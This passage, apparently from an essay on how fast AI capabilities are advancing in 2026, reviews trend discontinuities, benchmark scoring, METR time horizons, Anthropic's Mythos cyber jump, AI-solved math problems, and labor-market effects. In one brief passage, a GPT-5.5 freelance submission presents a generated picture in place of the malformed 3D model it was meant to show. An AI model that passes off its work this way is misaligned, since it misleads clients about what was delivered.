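A single general ability could improve smoothly for decades without any threshold. On Goertzel's account, by contrast, AGI would arrive abruptly because it needs many components. The evidence on factors is therefore less useful for predicting how suddenly AGI will arrive than for predicting how widely each improvement will spread.

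The models that lead in mathematics and coding also play unfamiliar games well, and no company had to build a separate system for each. This counts against a strong version of Hanson's view. Hanson can fairly answer that all these tasks take place on a screen and have answers a computer can mark. The benchmark studies don't show that the same models would learn to manage a hospital any faster, and his forecast of slow economic change depends on jobs like that.

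The claim that a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it had more support in July than it does now. Opus 5's trouble with unfamiliar combinations of rules was what Ruthenis would expect from a system limited to problems close to its training data. Astra's results are much harder to explain as the work of such a system, unless OpenAI trained it on very similar games.

Better memory alone raised Astra's score from 62.7 to nearly 100 percent, which gives some support to the idea that AI lacks one or two important parts. But Goertzel and Wigmore's stronger hypothesis, that an incomplete system can hardly do anything, predicts a starting score much lower than 62.7 percent.

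The evidence best fits a broad core of ability that helps with many tasks, plus several parts, such as memory, that developers have to supply separately. This moderately favors the gradual view, because a system with the core and only some of the other parts is already worth buying. But gains in particular kinds of work could still be abrupt when developers add the one part a capable model lacked.

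## Has measured progress come in jumps?

Most technologies improve in small steps, with an occasional leap worth a century or more of earlier progress. AI has made no leap of that size on any broad measure of ability, although progress seems to have sped up since 2024. Some narrower measures have changed much more abruptly. In the second half of 2026, for example, AI went from solving a few minor open problems in mathematics to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

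### How often technologies jump

To find out how common discontinuities are, AI Impacts collected inventions that seemed abrupt, including some that the public had suggested. It then looked for measures with enough historical data and calculated how many years ahead of trend each new record came. It examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to cotton gins. Twenty had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more. Many of these trends were so patchy that a departure from them was not very surprising. Only ten events clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once.

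One jump came with the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that planes had been improving for years without affecting the record for the fastest crossing. The Wright brothers' first plane, in 1903, was about as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Planes got faster every few years, but liners kept the record because no plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. When one did, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. This could happen without a jump in either the speed or the range of planes.

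Another was the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1858, which put the speed of sending a short message about 2,000 years ahead of its trend. The cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

AI Impacts chose trends that people already suspected had jumped, so it treats its results as an upper limit. In the average trend, the chance of a large, clear jump was about 0.1 percent per year, or roughly 1 percent per decade. The figure might be higher for a modern technology, because the average includes some very long stretches of ancient history and most of the jumps came after 1800. Although large jumps were rare, they accounted for 14 percent of all the progress in the average trend.

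Grace noticed that particular features of products, such as the size of ships, jumped much more often than other measures (4.6 times per trend, versus 0.7). Jumps also tended to come with changes in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends that sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, 14 had at least one such change that coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a sign that further progress may be faster too.

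The survey included two historical AI trends, and neither jumped ahead by ten years' worth of progress. The ratings of chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a program four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the boom in neural networks, was only a few years ahead of a trend that covered two years.

### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

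*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) reported that some abilities appeared suddenly as models grew. For example, small versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, but the score rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

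In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the scoring had produced most of these jumps. A model that gets three digits of a four-digit sum right scores zero if the test requires the exact answer. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, the curves became smooth. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

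The effect is large for any task with many steps. If a task needs ten correct steps and the model gets each one right independently with probability $p$, it completes the task with probability $p^{10}$.

| Accuracy at each step | Average number of correct steps | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

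In a ten-step task where every step must be correct, raising accuracy on each step from 80 to 95 percent adds only one and a half correct steps on average, but it raises the success rate for the whole task from 11 to 60 percent. A researcher who tracked accuracy on individual steps would have expected the improvement.

This is a good answer to the claim that abilities appear unpredictably, but the sudden gains are still real. A company that needs all ten steps has little use for a system that usually completes only eight. Accuracy at each step is the better measure for forecasting, but success at the whole task is closer to what customers pay for.

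Later work suggested that scoring did not fully explain the jumps. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tests, models did no better than chance until their average error at predicting text fell below a certain level. This was true even when the tests gave partial credit. The models in all these studies are now very old, but the lesson about scoring applies to every benchmark since.

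### The length of tasks AI can complete

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this is measured. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

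A model with a two-hour horizon may succeed every time at some two-hour tasks and fail every time at others, rather than having even odds on each. GPT-5, from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who were new to the project, so someone who knew it well would probably be faster.

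In January, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks, up from 170.

| Models included | Doubling time of the horizon | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (interval 107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Growth appears to have sped up a lot, but part of the change came from the choice of tasks. On the old set of tasks, the doubling time was 165 days measured from 2023 and 109 days measured from 2024. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which steepened the trend between them. Both sets show faster growth in recent years, so the acceleration is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

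The measure is also too imprecise to reveal a modest jump. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The top of that range is 4.3 times the bottom, a gap of about nine months' progress at the rate since 2023. A model seven months ahead of the trend could easily look normal, so the smoothness of METR's line is weaker evidence against jumps than it seems. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because the models attempt the same tasks. A ten-year discontinuity on the 196-day trend would be obvious, because it would take a model from five hours to about a thousand years of full-time work.

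Horizons can also grow very quickly when error rates fall only a little. If an agent has a 5 percent chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, it has even odds of finishing a task of about 13.5 hours. If that chance falls to 1 percent, the horizon rises to about 69 hours. The horizon grows without limit as the chance approaches zero, so a sharp upward bend in the trend doesn't necessarily mean that anything new has happened inside the models.

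Some of the growth comes from letting models write out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (CoT stands for "chain of thought") measured how well models answer without doing so. The best models, such as GPT-5.5, had a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take people about three minutes, and this time horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. The questions differ from METR's tasks, so the two rates are only loosely comparable. Still, the gap between the rates suggests that models owe much of their progress on longer tasks to working through problems in writing, which companies began training them to do in earnest in 2024.

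By May 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's tests to measure reliably. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and its January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only five of which people had been timed on. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with harder tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. The models did less well on work that required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

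METR's exponential trend therefore describes progress on tasks with clear success criteria. The group expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a steady trend in software does not show whether progress elsewhere will be steady, sudden or hardly noticeable.

### Combined capability indices

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100 percent. To avoid this problem, Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into one index, estimating every model's ability and every test's difficulty together. If a model was scored on both an old test and a new one, its scores help place the two tests on the same scale, so researchers can compare models that were never scored on the same test.

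In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best score on this index had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic since October 2025 suggests another acceleration, because its comparison period began in March 2024, when progress was already fast. But the two studies cover different sets of models, so it would be a mistake to multiply their figures.

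A single jump is hard to tell from a faster trend until later models are scored. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year, and a new model scores 5 points above the trend. A one-time jump would explain that score, but so would a growth rate that had doubled six months earlier. After another six months, scores would still be 5 points above the original trend if progress had continued at the old rate after the jump, but 10 points above it if the doubled rate had continued.

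The argument about Anthropic is roughly whether its models improved in a single jump or began improving at a faster rate. thezvi grants that someone looking only at the public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and no other change in the rate. Anthropic's more recent unreleased models make that reading difficult. Infobae reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure was higher because it included the unreleased models. So far the evidence favors a faster rate over a single jump, though it comes from few models.

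### The Mythos jump

Mythos Preview is the best candidate for a jump in 2026. Anthropic considered its hacking ability so dangerous that in April it gave the model only to selected organizations, which used it to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

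Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw, for example by making a program run an attacker's code. The evidence of a jump in finding new flaws is much weaker. Twenty-one organizations reported 142 percent more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262 percent more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and that much extra searching could have found many of those flaws even with older models. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

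Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks, where an attacker has to complete a long series of steps. Mythos Preview took over one of these networks completely in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done. As in the ten-step example, all-or-nothing scoring could turn a moderate gain at each step into that result. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly.

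Larger model size is one plausible cause of a jump. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi argues that Mythos Preview fits the trend once you account for its larger size and the time since earlier models, but that the renewed ability to build larger models was itself close to a break in the trend. On this account, some progress arrived together when larger models became practical.

Seven months is far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. Companies still rushed to fix their software, because the model had become capable enough for its attacks to be a serious threat. The episode better fits the view that gradual progress can have sudden effects than the view that ability itself jumps.

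### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one near-term event on which their forecasts differed. Christiano put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at about 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more. The Olympiad is an annual contest for high-school students with six very hard problems.

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard, each solving five of the six problems and scoring 35 points out of 42. Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely as Christiano did, so someone who began with equal confidence in the two should now favor Yudkowsky by about two to one. This is modest evidence for his view, since he too had thought the event more likely not to happen. Christiano had separately given a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem,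 and neither model solved it.

The result is stronger evidence of fast progress than of a jump. In 2024, DeepMind's systems had already scored 28 points, one short of that year's gold, although they needed up to three days for some problems and people had to translate the questions into formal notation. The 2025 models read the questions in English and kept to the contest's time limits. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that by early 2026 basically every leading model had reached gold on the latest Olympiad. Christiano had underestimated the pace, but the pattern was the one he expects, with a near miss first and then several companies reaching gold within months of one another.

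### The wave of solved problems

Progress in research mathematics came faster still. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* dates the start of the wave of AI solutions to May 2026, when OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that in September the company's models solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

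OpenAI gave its models roughly 4,000 open problems and on October 6 released results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of these results were full solutions and another 27 percent covered special cases. The results took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing each, at a cost the paper estimates very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Then on November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with unreleased Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

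djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

Before AI, mathematicians solved famous problems slowly. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were still open a century after they were proposed. At that rate, mathematicians would solve about one in three hundred in six months and take about 56 years to solve 32 out of 100. Measured by famous problems solved, the second half of 2026 was decades ahead of the trend. That progress would count as a substantial discontinuity if a single advance had produced it, but several models from competing companies contributed.

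This could have happened without a jump in ability, because a list of open problems leaves out everything people have already solved. Suppose the problems on the list require abilities spread evenly from 100 to 150, with two problems at each point, and AI improves by 20 points a year. It solves nothing on the list during the three years it takes to go from 40 to 100, then solves 20 problems in the next six months. Similarly, planes got steadily faster for years without breaking the transatlantic record.

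AI can also work on far more problems at once than people can. A few specialists might spend years on one famous conjecture, while OpenAI could try thousands within weeks. For this reason, the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Terence Tao predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* (December 2025) that within a few years AI would go through the literature and suddenly solve thousands of conjectures.

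The earlier record supports a fast trend. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, notes that three years earlier AI could not reliably add two numbers, and that a year earlier it had reached Olympiad gold. In August, a commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI noted that AI had solved 3 of the 50 open problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, mostly less interesting ones. The commenter guessed that OpenAI's models had succeeded at no more than 1 to 5 percent of the conjectures they tried. By October, about 6 percent of OpenAI's much larger set had full solutions. These sets differ in difficulty, so the figures can't establish a smooth curve, but they don't suggest that success went from nothing to nearly everything.

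The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to explain this way. Yudkowsky, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that people had named this problem decades in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, whereas one could suspect that the famous problems AI solved earlier just happened to be easy for it. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution in 2035.

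That was a very bad forecast, but forecasters can miss a fast trend as easily as a jump. A partial result had also come six weeks earlier. The hypothesis says that certain solutions of an equation, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, all lie on the center line of a strip. OpenAI's October release included a proof that none of them lie in the outer eighth on either side, where nobody had previously ruled out more than a sliver. Christiano's supporters can say that a weaker version came first, as they would predict, while Yudkowsky's can answer that six weeks is too short for it to be of much use.

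On balance, a rapid trend that passed the level of the best human mathematicians explains the wave better than a sudden leap in ability. In about 16 months, AI models went from matching the world's best high-school students to finding a proof that had eluded professionals for more than 150 years. OpenAI could test this explanation by giving the same 4,000 problems to its older models, but it has not published which problems its latest model failed to solve. A fair test would give credit for special cases and partial results, because counting only complete proofs would make the improvement look more sudden than it was.

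## What partly general systems have done in business and everyday life

AI's results in mathematics are weak evidence of how it would do in an ordinary job, because few jobs involve proving theorems. But researchers have also tested it on paid work, and firms and households have used it for four years. AI can now do much of the work in a few trades, and about half of people use it, but its effect on national output and employment has been much harder to find.

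### Two tests of paid work

In autumn 2025 two groups published tests of AI on paid work and got almost opposite results. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the sectors that contribute most to American output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and the tasks take a person about seven hours on average. Other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. In the first round, on 220 of the tasks, they judged the best model's work at least as good as the expert's 47.6 percent of the time.

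In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on 240 complete projects, most of them from freelancers on the website Upwork. On average, a project took a person 29 hours and cost $633. Three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and find it at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system passed on 2.5 percent of projects, mostly cheap ones, so it would have earned only 1.2 percent of the projects' total value.

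Scores on both tests have risen a lot, but the gap remains. The same model, GPT-5.5, has taken both.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Reports, spreadsheets, emails | 3D models, video, design, audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best score in autumn 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| GPT-5.5 in 2026 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026 | – | 15.8% |

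OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports the GDPval score for GPT-5.5, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the newer freelance scores. Fable 5 ranks first in Scale AI's public ranking, the *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Christiano's figure of about 40 percent in November appears to refer to the same index. If it does, the best score more than doubled again within months.

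### Why the scores differ

The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on long projects than on short ones, so length doesn't seem to explain the difference, even though the freelance projects take people four times as long. The models could finish some digital art and code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music.

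Another possibility is that models fail because a project has many parts and the client needs all of them. If a project had 17 independent parts and GPT-5.5 did each one as reliably as it does GDPval tasks, it would get everything right about 6 percent of the time, which is roughly its actual score. But models don't fail more often at longer projects, which presumably have more parts, and this counts against the explanation.

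The kind of work probably matters most. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, while most of the freelance projects produce visual or audio work. One project required a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. AI is generally weaker at this kind of work than at text.

AI is also bad at checking such work, which requires opening the files in professional software and looking for faults. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25 percent for the human evaluators.

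Better test conditions account for some of the improvement. At first, models had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. The latest ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticize their drafts. But Fable 5 scored two and a half times as high as GPT-5.5 under broadly similar conditions (though with a larger budget), so the model matters too.

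Even a perfect score on either test would not mean that AI could do the whole job, because both tests give the model complete instructions and leave out conversations with clients and colleagues. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from GDPval tasks, the results got worse. Brand and Burnham expect AI that scores highly to change jobs as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time doing the work and more time planning and checking it.

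Steady gains on the freelance test could still have sudden effects on the market. Suppose every attempt costs $150, the most the testers let Fable 5 spend on a project. At a success rate of 15.8 percent, a client would spend about $950 for each acceptable result, which is more than the average freelancer charged. At 40 percent, the cost would fall to $375. The break-even point is about 24 percent, so AI could go from more expensive than freelancers to much cheaper in a few months. This estimate leaves out the cost of checking the work and assumes that clients can't tell in advance which projects AI will do well, though many of them probably can.

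Newer tests are stricter, and scores depend heavily on how strict the test is. According to Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 78.3 percent in November on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work with many steps, but only 15 percent on a set of legal assignments. A model passes one of these assignments only if it meets every requirement in a detailed brief, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

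Scoring also affects how fast progress looks. On AutomationBench, a test of routine business processes from the software company Zapier, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 percent. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own version, scored the same two models at 60 and 69 percent. It also found that Astra was better than Sol at simulated projects lasting several weeks but slightly worse at GDPval tasks, where it took about half as many steps.

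### Software

AI has changed software more than any other large industry. One of the best-documented cases is Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's roughly 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig into another, Rust, in 11 days with one engineer supervising.

That engineer was Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, which Anthropic had bought in December 2025. Sumner used a version of Claude Fable 5 that was not yet on sale, so few companies could have done the same at the time. The rewrite also took a lot of human planning. The developer Willison (2026) describes trial runs and a system in which agents looked for faults in one another's work. Anthropic's coding tool has used the new version since June. Sumner reported that it started 10 percent faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone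 noticed", and Willison found signs of the new version in an ordinary copy of the tool.

GitHub, which stores code for most of the world's programmers, used its Copilot coding agent to rewrite the agent's own underlying software in the Rust programming language. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says a rewrite of this size, 800,000 lines, was unaffordable before agents. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that it took 14.5 weeks and 128 batches of changes, with automated tests and human review, while GitHub kept releasing updates. One engineer did most of the work with a team's support. According to Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, the AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line, and the engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

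The average batch had more than 6,000 lines, so the reviewers probably relied heavily on the automated tests. Rewriting suits AI unusually well because the old program describes exactly what the new one should do, and a computer can compare the two. A decision about what a new product should do is much harder to check.

Programmers used to consider rewriting a working program from scratch a classic mistake. Engineer's Codex lists recent rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord, and argues that the economics of rewriting have changed. But customers get much the same product, only faster or with fewer crashes, so years of engineering work can get done without adding much to measured output.

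AI can also cost more than firms expect. Observer's *GitHub COO Kyle Daigle Says the Real A.I. Coding Battle Is About* (2026) reports that Uber used up its AI budget in four months. Firms will not automate everything AI can do if it costs more than they expected to save.

### Customer service, taxis and medicine

In customer service, AI handles routine questions and people handle the rest. In early 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents. The next year its chief executive said that cutting costs had lowered quality. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach one, though the assistant still answered most inquiries.

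AI can also help the agents themselves. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied about 5,000 support agents whose employer had introduced an AI assistant in 2020 and 2021. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Experienced agents gained little, while new agents gained the most, apparently because the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents.

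Driverless taxis are narrow AI, but they show how long it can take to replace a worker completely. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. In 2025 Waymo gave about 14 million rides with nobody at the wheel, in only a few American cities. Its researchers compared 57 million miles driven by its cars with human driving in the same places and found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

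People still clean and charge driverless cars, rescue stuck ones and respond to the cars' requests for guidance. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco, and the cars sent so many requests for confirmation at once that the staff could not keep up, and cars stopped in the street.

In medicine, the strongest evidence also comes from a narrow system. A Swedish trial of AI in breast-cancer screening enrolled more than 100,000 women. The AI sorted the scans by risk so that one radiologist, instead of the usual two, read most of them, which cut the reading work by 44 percent. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed 12 percent fewer cancers appearing between screenings. The women had joined in 2021 and 2022, so confirming the benefit took about four years, and better software could not have shortened that by much.

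### Businesses run by an agent

A few experiments have put an AI in charge of a whole business, which tests how well it can combine tasks it does well separately. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Claude chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs staff stocked the shelves. It found suppliers easily, but it sold metal cubes for less than they cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and the shop lost money.

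Newer models with better tools for tracking costs did much better later that year, although customers could still talk them into bad deals. Andon Labs has since tried a café. These businesses are tiny, and the company running the experiment can step in when something goes wrong, so they are better evidence of AI's weaknesses than of how soon it could run an ordinary firm. In the first shop, the AI failed mainly at remembering its costs and refusing requests, which an owner would expect any new shop assistant to be able to do.

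### Everyday life

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that about 53 percent of people were using generative AI within three years of its reaching the mass market, a faster spread than that of the personal computer or the internet. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a large sample of conversations and found that by mid-2025 more than 70 percent of messages were not about work. Practical advice, looking things up and help with writing made up nearly four fifths of conversations.

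People use AI at work for tasks they would once have asked a colleague to do. OpenAI researchers examined more than 800,000 messages from American ChatGPT users in *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026). About 17 percent of the work messages concerned tasks from an occupation other than the user's. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) gives the examples of a salesperson exploring customer data without an analyst and a small-business owner reviewing a contract. This fits partial generality well, because a system that does many jobs less well than a specialist is most useful to people who can't do those jobs at all, and those people are also the least able to notice its mistakes.

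In a 2023 trial at Harvard, physics students learned more in less time from an AI tutor than from a well-taught class. The instructors had written the lessons and given the tutor worked solutions, which kept it from making mistakes.

AI assistants make mistakes about the news. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 18 countries check about 3,000 answers from four popular assistants. The journalists found a serious problem in 45 percent of the answers, most often with the sources. Newer models are probably more accurate, but the contrast with the tutor still applies, because nobody prepares correct answers in advance for someone who asks about this morning's news.

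### What firms report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI. Most of the executives used it themselves, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week. More than 80 percent of firms said AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years.

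The firms expected more from the next three years, forecasting that AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. That productivity gain is less than half a percent a year, far too little for a slow takeoff by Christiano's criterion. Executives may be bad at predicting AI's effects, especially if they rarely use it. They also answered before the much more capable models of late 2026 came out.

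American output per hour grew by roughly 2 to 3 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, compared with about 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. AI may have contributed, but productivity growth varies even without new technology, and the economy was still adjusting after the pandemic.

These figures leave out some of the benefit. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 Americans were getting $172 billion a year of value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it. That is about $640 per adult, and just over half a percent of national output. If someone gets free help with a tax form instead of paying an accountant, measured output falls even though the person is better off.

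### Jobs and pay

The best-known evidence of job losses concerns young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. After late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations did not see this decline. The pattern held when the researchers compared workers within the same firm, so it does not merely reflect struggling companies employing more programmers.

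In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, to official records. They ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than about 1 percent. Workers who used the models reported saving around 3 percent of their working time.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a firm that stops hiring beginners changes the jobs available to 23-year-olds long before it changes average pay or hours. Denmark also has different labor laws, and the Danish data end in 2024, before AI agents were very useful. AI may not explain all of the American decline, since in late 2022 interest rates were also rising and technology companies were cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic.

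Companies now often blame AI for job cuts. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas of more than 100,000 such cuts in the first half of 2026. American employers lay off about 10 million people in a typical half-year, so this is about 1 percent of the total. The count could be too high because AI is a more flattering explanation than falling sales, or too low because it leaves out jobs that firms never advertise.

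Freelance work should react sooner, because clients can stop ordering without laying anyone off. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes UCLA research on almost 50,000 Upwork freelancers between January 2021 and March 2026. Demand fell by about 7 percent in the categories most exposed to language models. Education, experience and ratings also became less useful for predicting who got hired, while price became more useful. One would expect this if AI lets a mediocre writer produce work nearly as good as an excellent writer's.

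Beginners seem to have lost the most. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that entry-level postings on Upwork fell by 29.3 percent in the first half of 2026, while postings overall fell by 19.1 percent. Upwork told investors that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. The overall fall is too large to attribute entirely to AI without knowing how Upwork's competitors did.

Some freelance work is growing. The number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90 percent in the year to early 2026, while average income per contract fell by 13 percent, so total spending on them rose by about 65 percent. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Nearly half of the new AI-related technical jobs require expert experience, according to Huxiu, so they are little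 help to beginners.

Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment, but the payroll study found fewer jobs for young people and little change in pay. Employers rarely cut current workers' wages, but they can easily hire fewer new people. Freelancers set a new price for every job, and the growing importance of price in their market fits Imas's prediction better.

### Revenue, small firms and data centers

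Stanford HAI describes the revenue growth of the leading AI companies as historically rapid. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to about $9 billion at the end. Customers evidently find current systems worth buying, although some of the revenue comes from other AI businesses and from firms that are still experimenting.

A few new firms have been organized around AI from the start. Lovable, a Swedish company whose product builds software from plain descriptions, reached an annual revenue rate of $100 million in July 2025, eight months after its launch, with 45 employees. That is more than $2 million per employee, over ten times what the average American worker produces. The comparison overstates Lovable's productivity because revenue is not value added, and a company like this pays much of its revenue to the developers of the models. Lovable is also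 one of the most successful of many start-ups. But it shows that a firm with no old habits to change can reach high revenue with very few people.

So far, building AI has affected national output more than using it has, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Building a data center adds to output even if no customer ever uses its chips. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in software and information-processing equipment made up about 4 percent of the American economy in the first half of 2025 but 92 percent of its growth.

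That calculation exaggerates the contribution of AI. The category includes ordinary computers and software, and America imports many of the chips. Without the boom, some of the money and electricity would have gone to other projects. Corporate investment in AI more than doubled during 2025, according to Stanford HAI, so construction probably continued to support growth. It could do so for years without making accountants or nurses more productive. Growth would slow if investors lost confidence, even if the technology kept improving.

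### Which view the facts resemble

So far the economy looks most like the one Narayanan and Kapoor describe. AI has taken over tasks much more often than whole jobs, people have moved toward deciding and checking, and most firms report no change in productivity after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect delays like those of the Swedish trial and Waymo's long development.

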